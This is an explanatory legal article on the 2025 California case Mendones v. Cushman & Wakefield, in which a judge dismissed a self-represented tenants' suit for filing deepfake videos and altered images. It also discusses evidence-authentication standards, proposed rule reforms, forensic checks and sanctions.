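# Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield: the 2025 dismissal over deepfake video evidence

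## The lawsuit, and how courts authenticated video by mid-2025

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* is a California housing lawsuit that ended in September 2025, when a judge found that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes, which are video, audio or images that someone makes or alters with generative AI and passes off as genuine. Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, sued the property company Cushman & Wakefield and other defendants in the Alameda County Superior Court (No. 23CV028772). According to QLS Proctor's *AI fabrications sink case*, they alleged that a neighbour in their apartment complex was harassing them and that the property managers failed to act on their complaint. Their evidence was screenshots of group chats, voicemails, security camera footage and videos in which other neighbours appeared to confirm the harassment. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images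 Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) records that they asked the court in March 2025 to rule in their favour without a trial, and that Judge Victoria Kolakowski came to suspect nine of the exhibits they filed with that request. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, wrote in *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* (Practice Source) that it might be one of the first major reported cases in which a court had to deal directly with deepfake evidence.

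### Winning on paper

Summary judgment is a ruling without trial, and in California section 437c of the Code of Civil Procedure governs it. Under the text Counsel Stack reproduces, a judge grants a motion for summary judgment if the papers show "no triable issue as to any material fact" and the law entitles the moving party to win. A plaintiff who files one must prove every element of the claim. The burden then shifts to the defendant, who must set out specific facts that show a real dispute and cannot simply deny the allegations.

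Because no witness appears in person, the parties rely on the forms of proof listed in section 437c. These are affidavits, declarations (written statements under penalty of perjury), admissions, answers to an opponent's written questions, depositions (sworn testimony taken out of court) and facts that a court may accept without proof. Whoever signs a declaration must have personal knowledge of the facts in it, be competent to testify about them, and set out evidence that would be admissible. The California Supreme Court has applied that last requirement to expert witnesses. If an expert's opinion would be inadmissible because the party offering it broke the disclosure rules, the judge must also exclude it at summary judgment if the other side objects.

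A video "testimonial" fits this scheme badly because a neighbour who talks to a phone camera has not sworn to anything. Normally, the neighbour would sign a declaration. A party who wants to use the video instead has to attach it to someone else's declaration and then overcome two objections. One is authentication, which requires the party to show that the evidence is what they say it is. The other is hearsay, the general bar on using out-of-court statements to prove the truth of what the speaker said. The Mendones videos would therefore have been open to both objections even if they had been genuine. But the opponent has to raise these objections, because under section 437c an evidentiary objection not made at the hearing is waived.

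Another provision makes a good forgery more dangerous at this stage. If a party is otherwise entitled to summary judgment, the judge may not refuse it merely because the declarants seem unreliable or because nobody has cross-examined them. There are exceptions for a fact that rests on the word of its sole witness and for a fact about someone's state of mind. Outside those exceptions, an opponent who suspects a fake needs evidence of their own. Even then, the usual result is only a trial, because a dispute about whether a video is genuine is a reason to deny the motion and continue the case. The section does require anyone who files an affidavit in bad faith to pay the expenses that the filing caused the other side.

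### "I recognise her in that video"

California law treats photographs and video recordings as "writings", so the rules for authenticating letters also apply to them. Section 1400 of the Evidence Code requires evidence "sufficient to sustain a finding" that the item is what the party offering it claims it is (FindLaw, *California Code, Evidence Code*, 2025). Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs federal courts and has been the focus of most of the national debate, is almost identical. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts amendments to the federal rules, called this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2025). Lawyers call it the prima facie standard. It requires enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the item genuine, but the judge does not have to believe that it is.

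The leading California case on authenticating video is *People v. Goldsmith*, which concerned a traffic camera. In March 2009 an automated system in Inglewood took three photographs and a 12-second video of Carmen Goldsmith's car entering an intersection at 53 miles per hour, 0.27 seconds after the light had turned red. The only witness was a police investigator who had not seen the event but explained how the system worked. Goldsmith argued that this testimony was not enough to authenticate the images. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2014) rejected the argument and upheld the $436 fine. Under the ruling, a video can be authenticated by other testimony, circumstantial evidence, or its content and location, without testimony from the person who shot it. If the evidence also supports an inference that the video is not authentic, a court can still admit the video, but the conflict affects how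 much weight it deserves.

The ruling reflected an older confidence in cameras. The court quoted its own 1963 decision, which had described a camera's memory as "without question more accurate and reliable than that of a human witness". That assumption was fair for a pole-mounted camera maintained by a contractor, but it is much less sound for a file that a litigant has uploaded to a shared drive.

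The higher threshold reformers want is the preponderance standard, under which the judge must find the item more likely than not genuine. Suppose a party offers a video of a woman admitting that she threatened a tenant, and a witness who has known her for years testifies, "I recognise her in that video." The opposing party objects and calls an expert, who testifies that the lips do not match the words. Under the prima facie standard, the judge must admit the video because a reasonable juror could believe the acquaintance, and the jury will hear the expert and decide whether the video is genuine. Under the preponderance standard, the judge weighs the testimony of both witnesses before deciding whether to admit the video. A judge who thought there was a 40 percent chance that the video was genuine would have to exclude it under this standard, but admit it under the prima facie standard.

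In *USA v. Khalilian*, as Mitchell recounts in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, the defence tried to exclude a recording of threats on the ground that it could be a deepfake. Prosecutors suggested that a witness familiar with the defendant's voice could confirm that it sounded like him. "That's probably enough to get it in," the court replied. This was a remark in discussion rather than a considered ruling, but it reflects the ordinary law. Mitchell doubts that such a light check is adequate now that anyone can imitate a voice. The doubt seems right. Such testimony is good for telling one person from another, but it is nearly useless for telling a recording of a person from an imitation, because an honest witness will "recognise" both.

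California judges could still require more than the minimum. *Goldsmith* itself allows the proof to vary with "the degree of possibility of error", which gives a judge some room to ask for more when forgery is easy. Section 1402, in the older text of Justia's *Evidence Code Section 1400-1402* (2010), requires a party who produces a writing that appears altered in a material part to account for the alteration. For printed images, the state already had a version of the higher standard. Section 1553 presumes that a printout accurately represents the stored image, but if an opponent introduces evidence that the printout is inaccurate or unreliable, the party relying on it must prove its accuracy by a preponderance. This test only compares the printout with the file, so an accurate print of a fabricated image would pass.

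### Forged messages and disowned videos

Courts dealt with forged digital evidence well before generative AI. The best-known example is *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center*, a harassment suit in the federal court in Manhattan, in which the plaintiff produced an image of an offensive text message that she said had appeared on her iPhone 5. Berman, writing for the e-discovery organisation EDRM, describes how a defence expert exposed the forgery by showing that the message contained an emoji the phone's operating system could not display. The trial court dismissed the case in 2021. In 2023 the appeal court upheld the dismissal but set aside the penalty against the plaintiff's lawyer.

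*Rossbach* supports the view that existing law can cope, since the ordinary rules and an ordinary expert were enough. But a fact about a telephone exposed the forgery, and a casual reader would have found no such clue in the picture of the message. Finding the flaw took a defendant who could pay for forensic work.

Courts had also met the opposite problem, in which a party dismisses a real recording as a possible deepfake. The advantage gained this way is called the liar's dividend. Rebecca Delfino, a professor at LMU Loyola Law School, calls the courtroom version "the deepfake defense". In remarks to NPR that LMU Newsroom reprinted, she compared the situation to the "wild, wild west", with lawyers free to try the argument and see what happens. In *Huang v. Tesla*, the plaintiff asked the company to admit that a video of Elon Musk talking about the safety of its Autopilot system was authentic.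 Tesla refused, arguing that Musk's fame made him an obvious target for deepfakes. The judge rejected this argument because it would let any celebrity avoid responsibility for anything they had said on camera.

The standard of proof is hard to change. If a bare accusation of fakery were enough to trigger the preponderance standard, every opponent would have a reason to make one, and people with genuine recordings and little money would bear the cost. But an accuser who has to produce evidence first may be unable to find any if the fake is skilful.

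### What reformers had proposed

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer who teaches computer science at the University of Waterloo, proposed a two-step test to the federal committee. In an early version, the opponent of a piece of electronic evidence first had to show that it was more likely than not fabricated or altered. The proponent could still get it admitted by showing that its value as proof outweighed its prejudicial effect on the opponent. The first step was demanding because the victim of a forgery had to prove it before the other side had to do anything. The second was odd because a video that a judge has just found to be probably fake has little value as proof. Grimm and Grossman later relaxed the first step, so that the opponent needed only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find fabrication.

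Under the existing rules, the judge screens the evidence and the jury makes the final decision on whether it is genuine. Delfino's *Deepfakes on Trial* (2023) proposes that the judge decide whether audiovisual evidence is authentic and instruct the jury to accept that decision. This would deal with the deepfake defence, since a lawyer could no longer invite jurors to distrust a video the judge had found authentic. But a party wronged by a fake would lose the chance to persuade the jury after failing to persuade the judge. The change would matter less in a summary judgment motion like that of the Mendones plaintiffs, because a jury does not decide such motions.

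The federal committee decided on 2 May 2025 that it would not, for now, amend Rule 901 to deal with deepfakes. Furman explained that, despite all the commentary, courts had seen very few cases and had generally managed them under the existing rules. Because technology changes faster than the rules can, the committee would still refine a draft and hold it in reserve. The draft, a new Rule 901(c), would require the opponent to present some evidence of fabrication before the proponent had to prove authenticity by a preponderance of the evidence. The committee thought judges already had the tools to deal with the liar's dividend. They can exclude evidence whose tendency to mislead substantially outweighs its value, and stop lawyers from telling a jury, without supporting evidence, that nothing on a screen is believable.

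The second reason is stronger than the first. A count of known cases includes only the deepfakes that somebody noticed, so we would expect a low number whether fakes were rare or going undetected. The Mendones exhibits had already been in a California court's files since March.

At the same meeting the committee voted 8–1, with the Department of Justice opposed, to publish for comment a separate Rule 707. The rule would hold machine-generated evidence, such as a program's analysis of stock trades, to the standards for expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert. It would do little about deepfakes, because the party offering one denies that a machine generated it. Judge Matthewman was less patient with Rule 901 than the committee was, and his *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* argued that the current federal rules of evidence and procedure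 are "insufficient" for what is coming.

Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it in court. According to Practice Source, the Act also sets up a procedure for raising doubts about authenticity, requires disclosure when a party knows that evidence is altered or AI-generated, and moves these disputes to the period before trial, so that juries don't see evidence the judge has found to be fake. Schlegel conceded that such a law might not have stopped the Mendones plaintiffs, because they had no lawyer.

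The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute produced two bench cards, short guides for use in the courtroom, to help judges working under the existing rules. Thomson Reuters explains that one category, "acknowledged" AI evidence, covers material whose proponent is open about how it was made, such as an accident reconstruction. Delfino (2025), in *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities*, opens with an example from a sentencing hearing in Arizona. The family of Christopher Pelkey, an Army veteran whom the defendant had killed in a road rage incident, played an AI-made video of Pelkey addressing the court. "Unacknowledged" evidence covers deepfakes, doctored photographs and invented receipts that a party presents as real.

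According to the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence*, the four questions on the cards for a judge to ask are where the item came from, who has held it since (the chain of custody), what its metadata show (the data stored with a file about its device, software and date), and whether anyone has verified it. There is a practical reason to prefer these questions about a file's history to detection software. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* warns that detectors score well on clean test data but still cannot reliably identify AI-generated content, especially after a change as simple as applying a filter. If the answers leave the matter unclear, the guidance suggests that the judge appoint a neutral expert. That leaves open who would pay in a dispute between tenants without a lawyer and a large property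 company.

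## How the judge identified the fakes, March to September 2025

### From suspicion to sworn answers

Nine exhibits made Kolakowski suspicious when she reviewed the March motion: 3, 6A, 6B, 6C, 7, 21, 27, 35 and 40. Her main example in the order of 9 September 2025 (2025 WL 2613764), which Berman quotes, was a witness called Geri Haas. Exhibit 36 was a video of Haas that looked like a recording of a real conversation. Exhibits 6A and 6C also purported to show Haas speaking, but the woman in them had no facial expression and the footage looped.

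At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not contact them. This made the judge more suspicious. Witnesses who are dead or unreachable cannot confirm or deny under oath that they made the recorded statements. The remark proves little on its own, though, since witnesses do die or move away, and a recording may then be the only evidence they leave.

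On 11 July Kolakowski issued an order to show cause, which requires a party to explain why it should not be penalised. According to eDiscovery Today, the plaintiffs risked a terminating sanction, which ends the offending party's case, and referral to the district attorney for prosecution. They also had to answer a list of questions under oath. To decide whether the plaintiffs deserved a penalty, the judge had to go beyond the prima facie standard and decide for herself whether the exhibits were fake.

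The plaintiffs replied in declarations. Maridol Mendones stated that videos 6A to 6D all involved AI and blamed Haas, who she said had provided the testimonial. The plaintiffs identified the chat in exhibit 35 as Instagram and the one in exhibit 40 as a Zoom group chat on an iPhone, and they supplied metadata for exhibit 6A. The judge relied on all of these answers, which gave her something to check besides the exhibits' appearance.

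Kolakowski then issued a tentative ruling, a proposed decision that a party can contest at a hearing. The plaintiffs contested it but did not attend the hearing on 9 September, and she adopted the ruling without hearing oral argument against her reading of the exhibits.

### The two videos of Geri Haas

Kolakowski found that exhibits 6A and 6C were deepfakes. She wrote that the woman in them bore a "passing resemblance" to the woman in exhibit 36 but was not the same person, and that their accents, volume, gestures and choice of words were very different. The judge also wrote that the speaker in the two videos was monotone and robotic, used odd words, and did not pause where a person would. The speaker's "mouth flap", an animators' term for a speaking character's lip movements, did not match her words.

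The comparison with exhibit 36 is the strongest evidence in the case. The plaintiffs had offered all three videos as recordings of Haas, so if the videos show different women, at least one must be false, whichever woman is the real Haas. This argument requires no knowledge of AI, but it was available only because the plaintiffs happened to file the genuine recording themselves.

Without exhibit 36, the judge would have had to rely on the faults alone, and most of those can have innocent causes. A nervous witness reading from a script may sound robotic, and a badly converted file can put the sound out of sync with the lips. All the faults together are much harder to explain innocently, especially after Maridol Mendones said the videos involved AI.

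Researchers were already using lip movement to detect deepfakes several years earlier. *Detecting Deep Fake Videos From Phoneme Viseme Mismatches* (2020) focuses on the sounds M, B and P, which require a speaker to close the mouth completely. In many deepfakes of that time, the lips stayed apart for these sounds. A judge can roughly test for this by pausing a video at the start of a word such as "manager".

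### The doorbell picture and the chats

Exhibit 7 contained pictures that appeared to come from a Ring doorbell camera and showed a man near the door. The man was in colour against a black and white background, and his lighting and sharpness did not match the scene. Kolakowski concluded that someone had stitched him into the photograph. Many doorbell cameras switch to black and white in the dark, but they switch the whole frame, so a single exposure would not produce this mixture. She found the exhibit "materially altered" but did not attribute it to AI, and someone could have made it with ordinary photo-editing software.

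Kolakowski noticed that the menu bar at the bottom of the "Instagram" chat screenshot matched the one in the "Zoom" chat screenshot, so both seemed to come from the same app. The style, size and spacing of the text in exhibit 40 also looked wrong to her, which suggested that someone had changed the names and messages. She found that both exhibits were products of generative AI or, at least, materially altered.

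This finding is weaker than the others, particularly for exhibit 35. The matching menu bars show that the plaintiffs had named the wrong app for at least one screenshot. That mistake is suspicious from people describing their own conversations, but a confused litigant could also mislabel a real chat. The irregular text is better evidence of tampering, but the judge described it only in exhibit 40.

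Kolakowski remained suspicious of the other four exhibits, 3, 6B, 21 and 27, but wrote that she did not have "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to investigate further. It is odd that she left 6B unresolved, because Maridol Mendones had already said that it involved AI. Mendones's answer also covered 6D, which was not among the nine suspect exhibits. In choosing a penalty, the judge relied on "at least two" AI-generated exhibits, which matches her firm findings on 6A and 6C.

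### The metadata and the old iPhone

The metadata contained unusual entries, including a copyright notice. The judge wrote that she "suspects" someone with access to the files and permission to edit them had added material later. Berman describes this as a finding that the metadata had been altered. The judge's more cautious wording was sensible because, although anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata with free software, some programs add entries of their own when a user exports a file.

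Kolakowski used the iPhone argument to answer Maridol Mendones, who had blamed Haas for the AI in the videos. According to the metadata, an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had recorded exhibit 6A with its rear camera. Kolakowski consulted Apple's website on 5 September and noted that Apple Intelligence, the company's built-in AI features, needs iOS 18 and an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or 16. She therefore found the explanation for the robotic speaker "unbelievable".

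The phone's age is evidence against the explanation that Haas filmed herself and AI features built into her phone distorted the video. It does not rule out that Haas or someone else ran a recording through a program on another computer.

Such programs existed long before Apple Intelligence. Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017) trained a neural network on many hours of Barack Obama's weekly addresses to learn which mouth shapes go with which sounds. Their system could then generate a mouth to match new audio and blend it into existing footage of him. *LipSync3D* (2021) describes a system that learned a person's talking face from only two to five minutes of video, which even an iPhone 6 Plus could have recorded.

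The argument also depends on metadata that the judge distrusted, as she acknowledged with the words "assuming the veracity of the metadata". If the metadata were false, someone had tampered with the evidence. If they were accurate, the file had come straight from a camera, which is hard to reconcile with Maridol Mendones's statement that AI was involved. Both possibilities were bad for the plaintiffs, but neither shows who made the video, so the phone's age cannot settle whether Haas or the plaintiffs were responsible.

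Berman calls this passage "Rossbach all over again", after the earlier case in which a forged message contained an emoji that the plaintiff's phone could not display. The resemblance is looser than Berman suggests, because the emoji proved that the exhibit was false, while the missing Apple Intelligence features proved, at most, that an excuse for the exhibit was false. The finding that 6A was a deepfake does not depend on the iPhone argument, because the comparison with exhibit 36 and Maridol Mendones's statement already support it.

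### Would these signs expose a newer fake?

Schlegel thought the Mendones deepfakes were crude enough for a judge to spot. But in a blog post quoted in Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, he warned that the technology had already reached a point "where many of us would struggle to tell the difference".

In February 2026 the National Center for State Courts published an article with CivAI, its partner in educating court leaders about AI risks. As a demonstration, CivAI used a popular consumer AI model to remake one of the fake videos and one of the fake group messages. The article calls the original video "incredibly primitive" and says anyone with a cheap monthly subscription could now produce a better one in moments.

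The demonstration shows how easy it has become to make a better fake, but not how often people would be fooled, because CivAI did not ask judges to tell its versions from real recordings. It also based the new video on the deepfake submitted to the court rather than on Haas's actual appearance, so the video presumably shows the same wrong woman with more natural movements. A comparison with exhibit 36 could still expose it. A more careful forger would start from a genuine recording of the witness, which the plaintiffs had.

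Some of the signs Kolakowski relied on would disappear sooner than others. Flat speech, looping footage and mismatched lips come from software limits that better software removes. The man shown in colour in exhibit 7 was a careless mistake that anyone could correct by turning him grey. A forger who confuses two apps can produce the matching menu bars even with a flawless image generator. Errors of this type will probably outlast the visual ones, although a patient forger can avoid them by checking the details.

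Fake messages can do serious harm even without a fake video. The National Center for State Courts describes a Florida woman who spent two days in jail because of text messages that appeared to show she had violated a protective order. Her former boyfriend had allegedly fabricated them with AI. She said no one had verified the evidence, and prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges.

The National Center for State Courts considers detection software unreliable and says it often needs recalibration when new AI tools come out. Its article gives no error rates for the software.

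When most evidence is genuine, even an accurate detector can flag more genuine videos than fakes. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 videos are fake, and that a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine ones. It would flag about 50 genuine videos and nine fakes, so roughly 85 percent of the flagged videos would be genuine. The same detector would be much more useful once other evidence had raised suspicion. If there was already a 50 percent chance that a video was fake, a flag would raise that to about 95 percent. It therefore makes more sense to use a detector on a suspect exhibit like 6B than to scan everything that parties file.

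Some fakes will never come before a judge. PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference?* points out that a party could produce a fabricated "smoking gun" during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and frighten the other side into settling. In that case, perhaps nobody outside the negotiation would examine the file.

### Checks that do not depend on visible flaws

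The most direct way to check a video testimonial is to question the person in it. Haas would know whether she had made the statements in 6A and 6C, so her answer would be much better evidence than an acquaintance's claim to recognise her. But a witness who has died can't be questioned, and a living witness who regrets a genuine recording has a motive to disown it.

The next step is to examine the original file and the device that recorded it. A forensic examiner with access to the phone can look for the original recording and check whether its date and file number fit those of the recordings made before and after it. The examiner can also look for editing apps and earlier versions of the file. Other people's copies are useful too, because a forger who alters a screenshot usually cannot change the messages on everyone else's phone. For a doorbell picture, the camera company may still have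 the footage on its servers.

These examinations cost money, and parties with genuine evidence may have to pay for them too. Mitchell describes how prosecutors in *Wisconsin v. Rittenhouse* wanted to use an iPad to enlarge a video that was already in evidence. The defence objected that Apple's zoom function used AI to manipulate the picture. The judge required the prosecutors to show through an expert that zooming would not alter the footage. They had no expert ready, so they could not zoom in.

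A cheaper method is to make the party offering the evidence describe its history in detail. PilieroMazza advises opponents to ask how the item was made, who requested it, who took part, and whether a qualified outside expert has reviewed it. The firm also suggests asking about other outputs and changes to the prompts, but those questions help only if the party admits to using AI. The questions about people and methods are useful even if the party denies it, because other witnesses and records can contradict the answers. Kolakowski's July questions worked similarly. The plaintiffs named Instagram and Zoom, which gave her a claim she could test against their own screenshots.

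Even official records may need this sort of questioning. Judge Erica Yew of the Santa Clara County Superior Court, quoted by the National Center for State Courts, gave the example of a forged vehicle title. If a county clerk failed to recognise the forgery and entered it in the official records, the forger could present the court with a certified copy that was authentic but contained false information.

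Cryptographic provenance signatures are meant to record a file's history from its creation. When a camera with this feature saves a recording, it calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone can later recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed the picture or the signed metadata. Under C2PA, an open standard for such signatures, editing programs can add their own signed record of what they changed.

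A signature of this kind on exhibit 6A could have shown whether its metadata were original, which the judge could only guess at. It would not have shown that the scene was real, since a person can point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake. Signatures are also easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot or a messaging app compresses a video. Many older phones, including the iPhone 6 Plus, never add them. A judge who treated every unsigned video as suspect would mostly penalise people for owning an old phone.

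## The dismissal and the refusal to reconsider, September to November 2025

Kolakowski found that the plaintiffs had filed fake evidence. As a sanction, she struck their complaint and dismissed the case with prejudice, so they cannot bring the same claim again. Two months later, she refused to reconsider.

### The power to end a case

Kolakowski relied on section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, according to DDG's *When Deepfakes Enter the Courtroom* (2025). Under that section, anyone who signs and files a paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have evidentiary support and that it serves no improper purpose, such as harassment. The duty applies to litigants as well as lawyers, as Judge Nathan Vu (2022) explained in an unrelated case, and courts judge their conduct by an objective standard, so a party who sincerely but unreasonably trusted a bad document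 can be in breach. A judge may also act without a complaint from the other side if she first issues an order to show cause, as Kolakowski did in July.

Section 128.7 limits any penalty to what is enough to deter the offender, or others in a similar position, from doing the same again. Within that limit, the judge has wide discretion and may impose no penalty. Lawzilla's *Robert Lindow v. Darren Wallace* reproduces a ruling in which the court declined to penalise a plaintiff who had no lawyer, noting that courts normally reserve these sanctions for "fairly blatant, bad conduct".

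Terminating sanctions require even more caution. Much of the California law on them comes from disputes over discovery. In a 2024 ruling in a suit against the Oakland school district, which Trellis reproduces, the Alameda court called a terminating sanction "a drastic penalty" that judges should use sparingly. In discovery disputes, the party must have wilfully failed to comply with an obligation. The party has usually disobeyed an earlier order too, but the court cited *New Albertsons v. Superior Court* (2008) to show that sufficiently egregious misconduct can justify a nonmonetary penalty even without an earlier order. Such dismissals remain unusual. Daily Journal's *Remote deposition coaching texts trigger rare tentative terminating sanctions* (2026) covers one proposed in Alameda County in May 2026.

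Forging a witness's testimony is blatant by any measure. The harder issue for Kolakowski was whether a milder penalty would have been enough.

### Fines, prosecutors and excluded exhibits

Kolakowski thought a fine would be too mild. She compared the case with *United States v. Hayes*, a federal case about invented citations, and wrote that the plaintiffs' use of AI "went beyond the submission of fictitious citations". The distinction makes sense, because a judge can look up a citation in a legal database within minutes, but checking a video of a private conversation may require the phone, the speaker and an expert.

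Courts usually respond to invented citations with financial penalties. Proskauer's *Quinteros v. Harbor Distrib., LLC* (2026) describes a California case in which the trial judge, also using section 128.7, ordered lawyers to pay $5,000 to their opponents and $1,000 to the court. Courts also order litigants without lawyers to pay. California Courts' *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a California appeals court ordered a self-represented husband and wife to cover their opponents' legal fees on appeal.

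In the passages Berman quotes, Kolakowski named three harms that made deepfakes worse: they undermine the court's ability to administer justice, erode public confidence in the judicial system, and burden overworked courts with the slow job of deciding whether pretrial evidence is real. Her order illustrates the third harm, since she left four suspect exhibits unresolved for lack of time, money and technical expertise.

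The judge also considered referring the plaintiffs to the district attorney and, according to DDG, cited the Penal Code's provisions on perjury (section 118) and forgery (section 470). She decided that a referral would be "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial". Her second reason is more persuasive, because a prosecution would not have ended the lawsuit, and the defendants would still have had to defend it. Whether a referral is more severe than dismissal is debatable, because the district attorney can decline to bring charges, whereas a dismissal takes effect at once.

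That left evidence sanctions, which exclude particular items, and issue sanctions, which treat a disputed point as settled against the offending party. Kolakowski objected that either would address only the fakes someone could identify, while others "might sneak through". Without strong safeguards against further abuse, she wrote, such a sanction would be "effectively toothless".

A worked example supports her. Suppose a plaintiff has a 30 percent chance of winning honestly and a 60 percent chance with a fake that nobody detects. If courts detect half of all fakes and merely exclude them, forgery raises the plaintiff's chance to 45 percent. If courts instead dismiss the case whenever they detect a fake, the forger's chance is 30 percent, the same as an honest plaintiff's. But dismissal deters forgery only if courts detect fakes reasonably often. If they detect one in five, the forger wins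 48 percent of the time even with dismissal as the penalty.

Her argument omits the option of excluding every recording and screenshot the plaintiffs had filed, genuine or not, and making them prove their case through witnesses whom the defendants could cross-examine. That would have kept out any more fakes of that kind without the court needing a forensic analysis. The plaintiffs would probably have struggled, since she had already found their sworn explanations not credible, but they could still have called Haas.

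Kolakowski instead found dismissal "proportional to the harm" that the plaintiffs had caused. In the passages Legal Futures quotes, she gave it a remedial and a deterrent purpose. It would stop the plaintiffs from pursuing a case in which they had egregiously violated the trust of the court and the defendants, and it would show the public that the court had "zero tolerance with attempting to pass deepfakes as evidence". PilieroMazza summarises this as zero tolerance for AI "evidence", which is too broad. A party who openly offers an AI-made reconstruction is not passing it off as anything else, and Kolakowski advised litigants to use generative AI "with great caution", not to avoid it.

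### "Suspected but never proved"

The plaintiffs had contested the tentative ruling and could have argued all this at the hearing on 9 September, but they missed it. The judge had not excused them, and the defendants' lawyers attended.

The plaintiffs asked the judge to reconsider the dismissal, arguing that she had suspected but never proved that the evidence was AI-generated. She denied the motion on 6 November. TechSpot's headline *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* is misleading because she dismissed the lawsuit only once.

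Section 1008 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires a motion for reconsideration to rest on new or different facts, circumstances or law. An argument that the judge misjudged the same evidence does not meet that requirement, which would ordinarily be enough to defeat the motion. The argument still deserves an answer on its merits, because litigants accused of filing deepfakes will make it again.

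Judges decide facts by weighing what the parties present. In California civil cases, the default standard is preponderance of the evidence, under section 115 of the Evidence Code. Section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure sets no higher standard, so Judge Kolakowski had to find it more likely than not that the exhibits were false. Some courts require stronger proof before ending a case for fraud. In a 2026 decision about a doctor's letter that contained a disputed extra sentence, a New York court cited the state's rule that fraud on the court requires clear and convincing proof that the party "acted knowingly".

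The finding that exhibits 6A and 6C were false looks secure even on the New York test, given the comparison with exhibit 36 and Maridol Mendones's own declaration. It is hard to see how a party can swear that a video involved AI and then object that nobody proved it. She might have meant that AI had only touched up a real recording of Haas, but that would not explain why a different woman appears.

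Kolakowski did not need an expert to compare two faces and two voices, which is within anyone's ordinary experience. Her remark that the videos' oddities were "typical features" of AI generation is more technical, and an expert would have strengthened it. But the penalty did not depend on that remark, because the videos would have been just as false if the plaintiffs had hired an actress to play Haas.

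Courts also accept video as genuine without experts. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a sexual abuse conviction. Police never found the device that recorded the video, but the victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her own body and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. If circumstantial evidence can get a video admitted, it can also show that a video is false, although a penalty requires more than the prima facie standard.

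The plaintiffs would have done better to attack the finding of intent. Kolakowski penalised them for "intentionally submitting false evidence", and Mendones's defence was that Haas had supplied the video. The judge rejected that defence largely because of the old iPhone, which cannot establish who made the video. Other facts support her conclusion better. The plaintiffs had filed exhibit 36, so they had a recording of the real Haas to compare with the other videos. Blaming Haas for a testimonial also doesn't explain the man pasted into the doorbell picture or the altered chat. These facts make knowing fraud the most likely explanation, though it is less certain than the falsity of the videos.

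Judge Carolyn Caietti (2024), relying on *Kumar v. Ramsey* (2021), noted that the evidentiary burden to avoid sanctions under section 128.7 is "light". The plaintiff in the case before her met it with a supporting declaration. A sworn statement from Haas that she had recorded 6A might have changed the outcome in *Mendones*.

### Losing the whole claim

The plaintiffs had no lawyer. Mealey's *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence* (2025) correctly describes them as "pro se", the American term for people who represent themselves. TechSpot mistakenly wrote of allegations that lawyers had presented the video, and OECD's *AI Deepfake Evidence Submitted in California Court Leads to Case Dismissal* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, repeats the mistake in a summary marked as AI-generated.

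The mistake matters because when a lawyer files fake evidence without the client's knowledge, a judge can fine the lawyer, report the lawyer to the state bar and let the client's claim continue. Here the plaintiffs filed the exhibits themselves, so there was no lawyer to punish instead.

One argument against dismissal is that forged evidence does not make the alleged harassment untrue. People with a real grievance sometimes invent proof of it, and exhibit 36 appeared to be a genuine recording. If the managers did ignore a real complaint, the dismissal spared them from answering for it. People without lawyers may also not understand how seriously courts treat an exhibit, and most will never read a trial court's order, so it is less likely to deter them. The National Center for State Courts reports that AI-generated evidence is currently a problem mainly in cases where a party has no lawyer,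 so people without lawyers will bear most of the penalties.

These are good reasons for leniency towards an honest mistake. If a tenant runs a dark doorbell clip through an AI enhancer and doesn't realise that the software has invented details, the court should exclude the clip but let the claim proceed. The reasons are much weaker when someone presents an AI-generated woman as a named witness, because nobody needs legal training to know that this is wrong.

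A contrasting case from New Mexico helps show the weak points in the Mendones dismissal. Carlos Maturin, who had no lawyer, sued T-Mobile for discrimination, repeatedly cited cases that did not exist, ignored an order to hand over information and missed his deposition. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Proposed Findings and Recommended Disposition* (2025), a magistrate judge advised against dismissal after weighing five factors: the harm to the defendant, the interference with the court's work, the litigant's culpability, whether the court had warned that dismissal was likely, and whether a lesser penalty would work. The last factor was decisive, and the magistrate judge recommended instead that Maturin pay the legal costs he had caused, disclose any use of AI in his filings and certify that he had checked everything it produced.

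That federal test does not bind a California judge. If we apply it to the Mendones plaintiffs, culpability and interference count heavily against them. The harm to the defendants was limited because the judge noticed the fakes before she ruled on the motion. The July order warned of dismissal only after the plaintiffs had filed the exhibits, so they could explain the filing but it was too late to prevent it. As a lesser penalty, the magistrate judge's solution of a certificate would not work well here, because the plaintiffs had already answered the court's questions untruthfully.

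Dismissal was therefore defensible, though Kolakowski's case for it would have been stronger if she had explained why excluding all the plaintiffs' recordings would be insufficient. Schlegel wrote in Practice Source that strong sanctions send a powerful message but "cannot be the only answer". He also warned that the system would collapse if every disputed voicemail or screenshot required a forensic investigation.

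### A trial court's order

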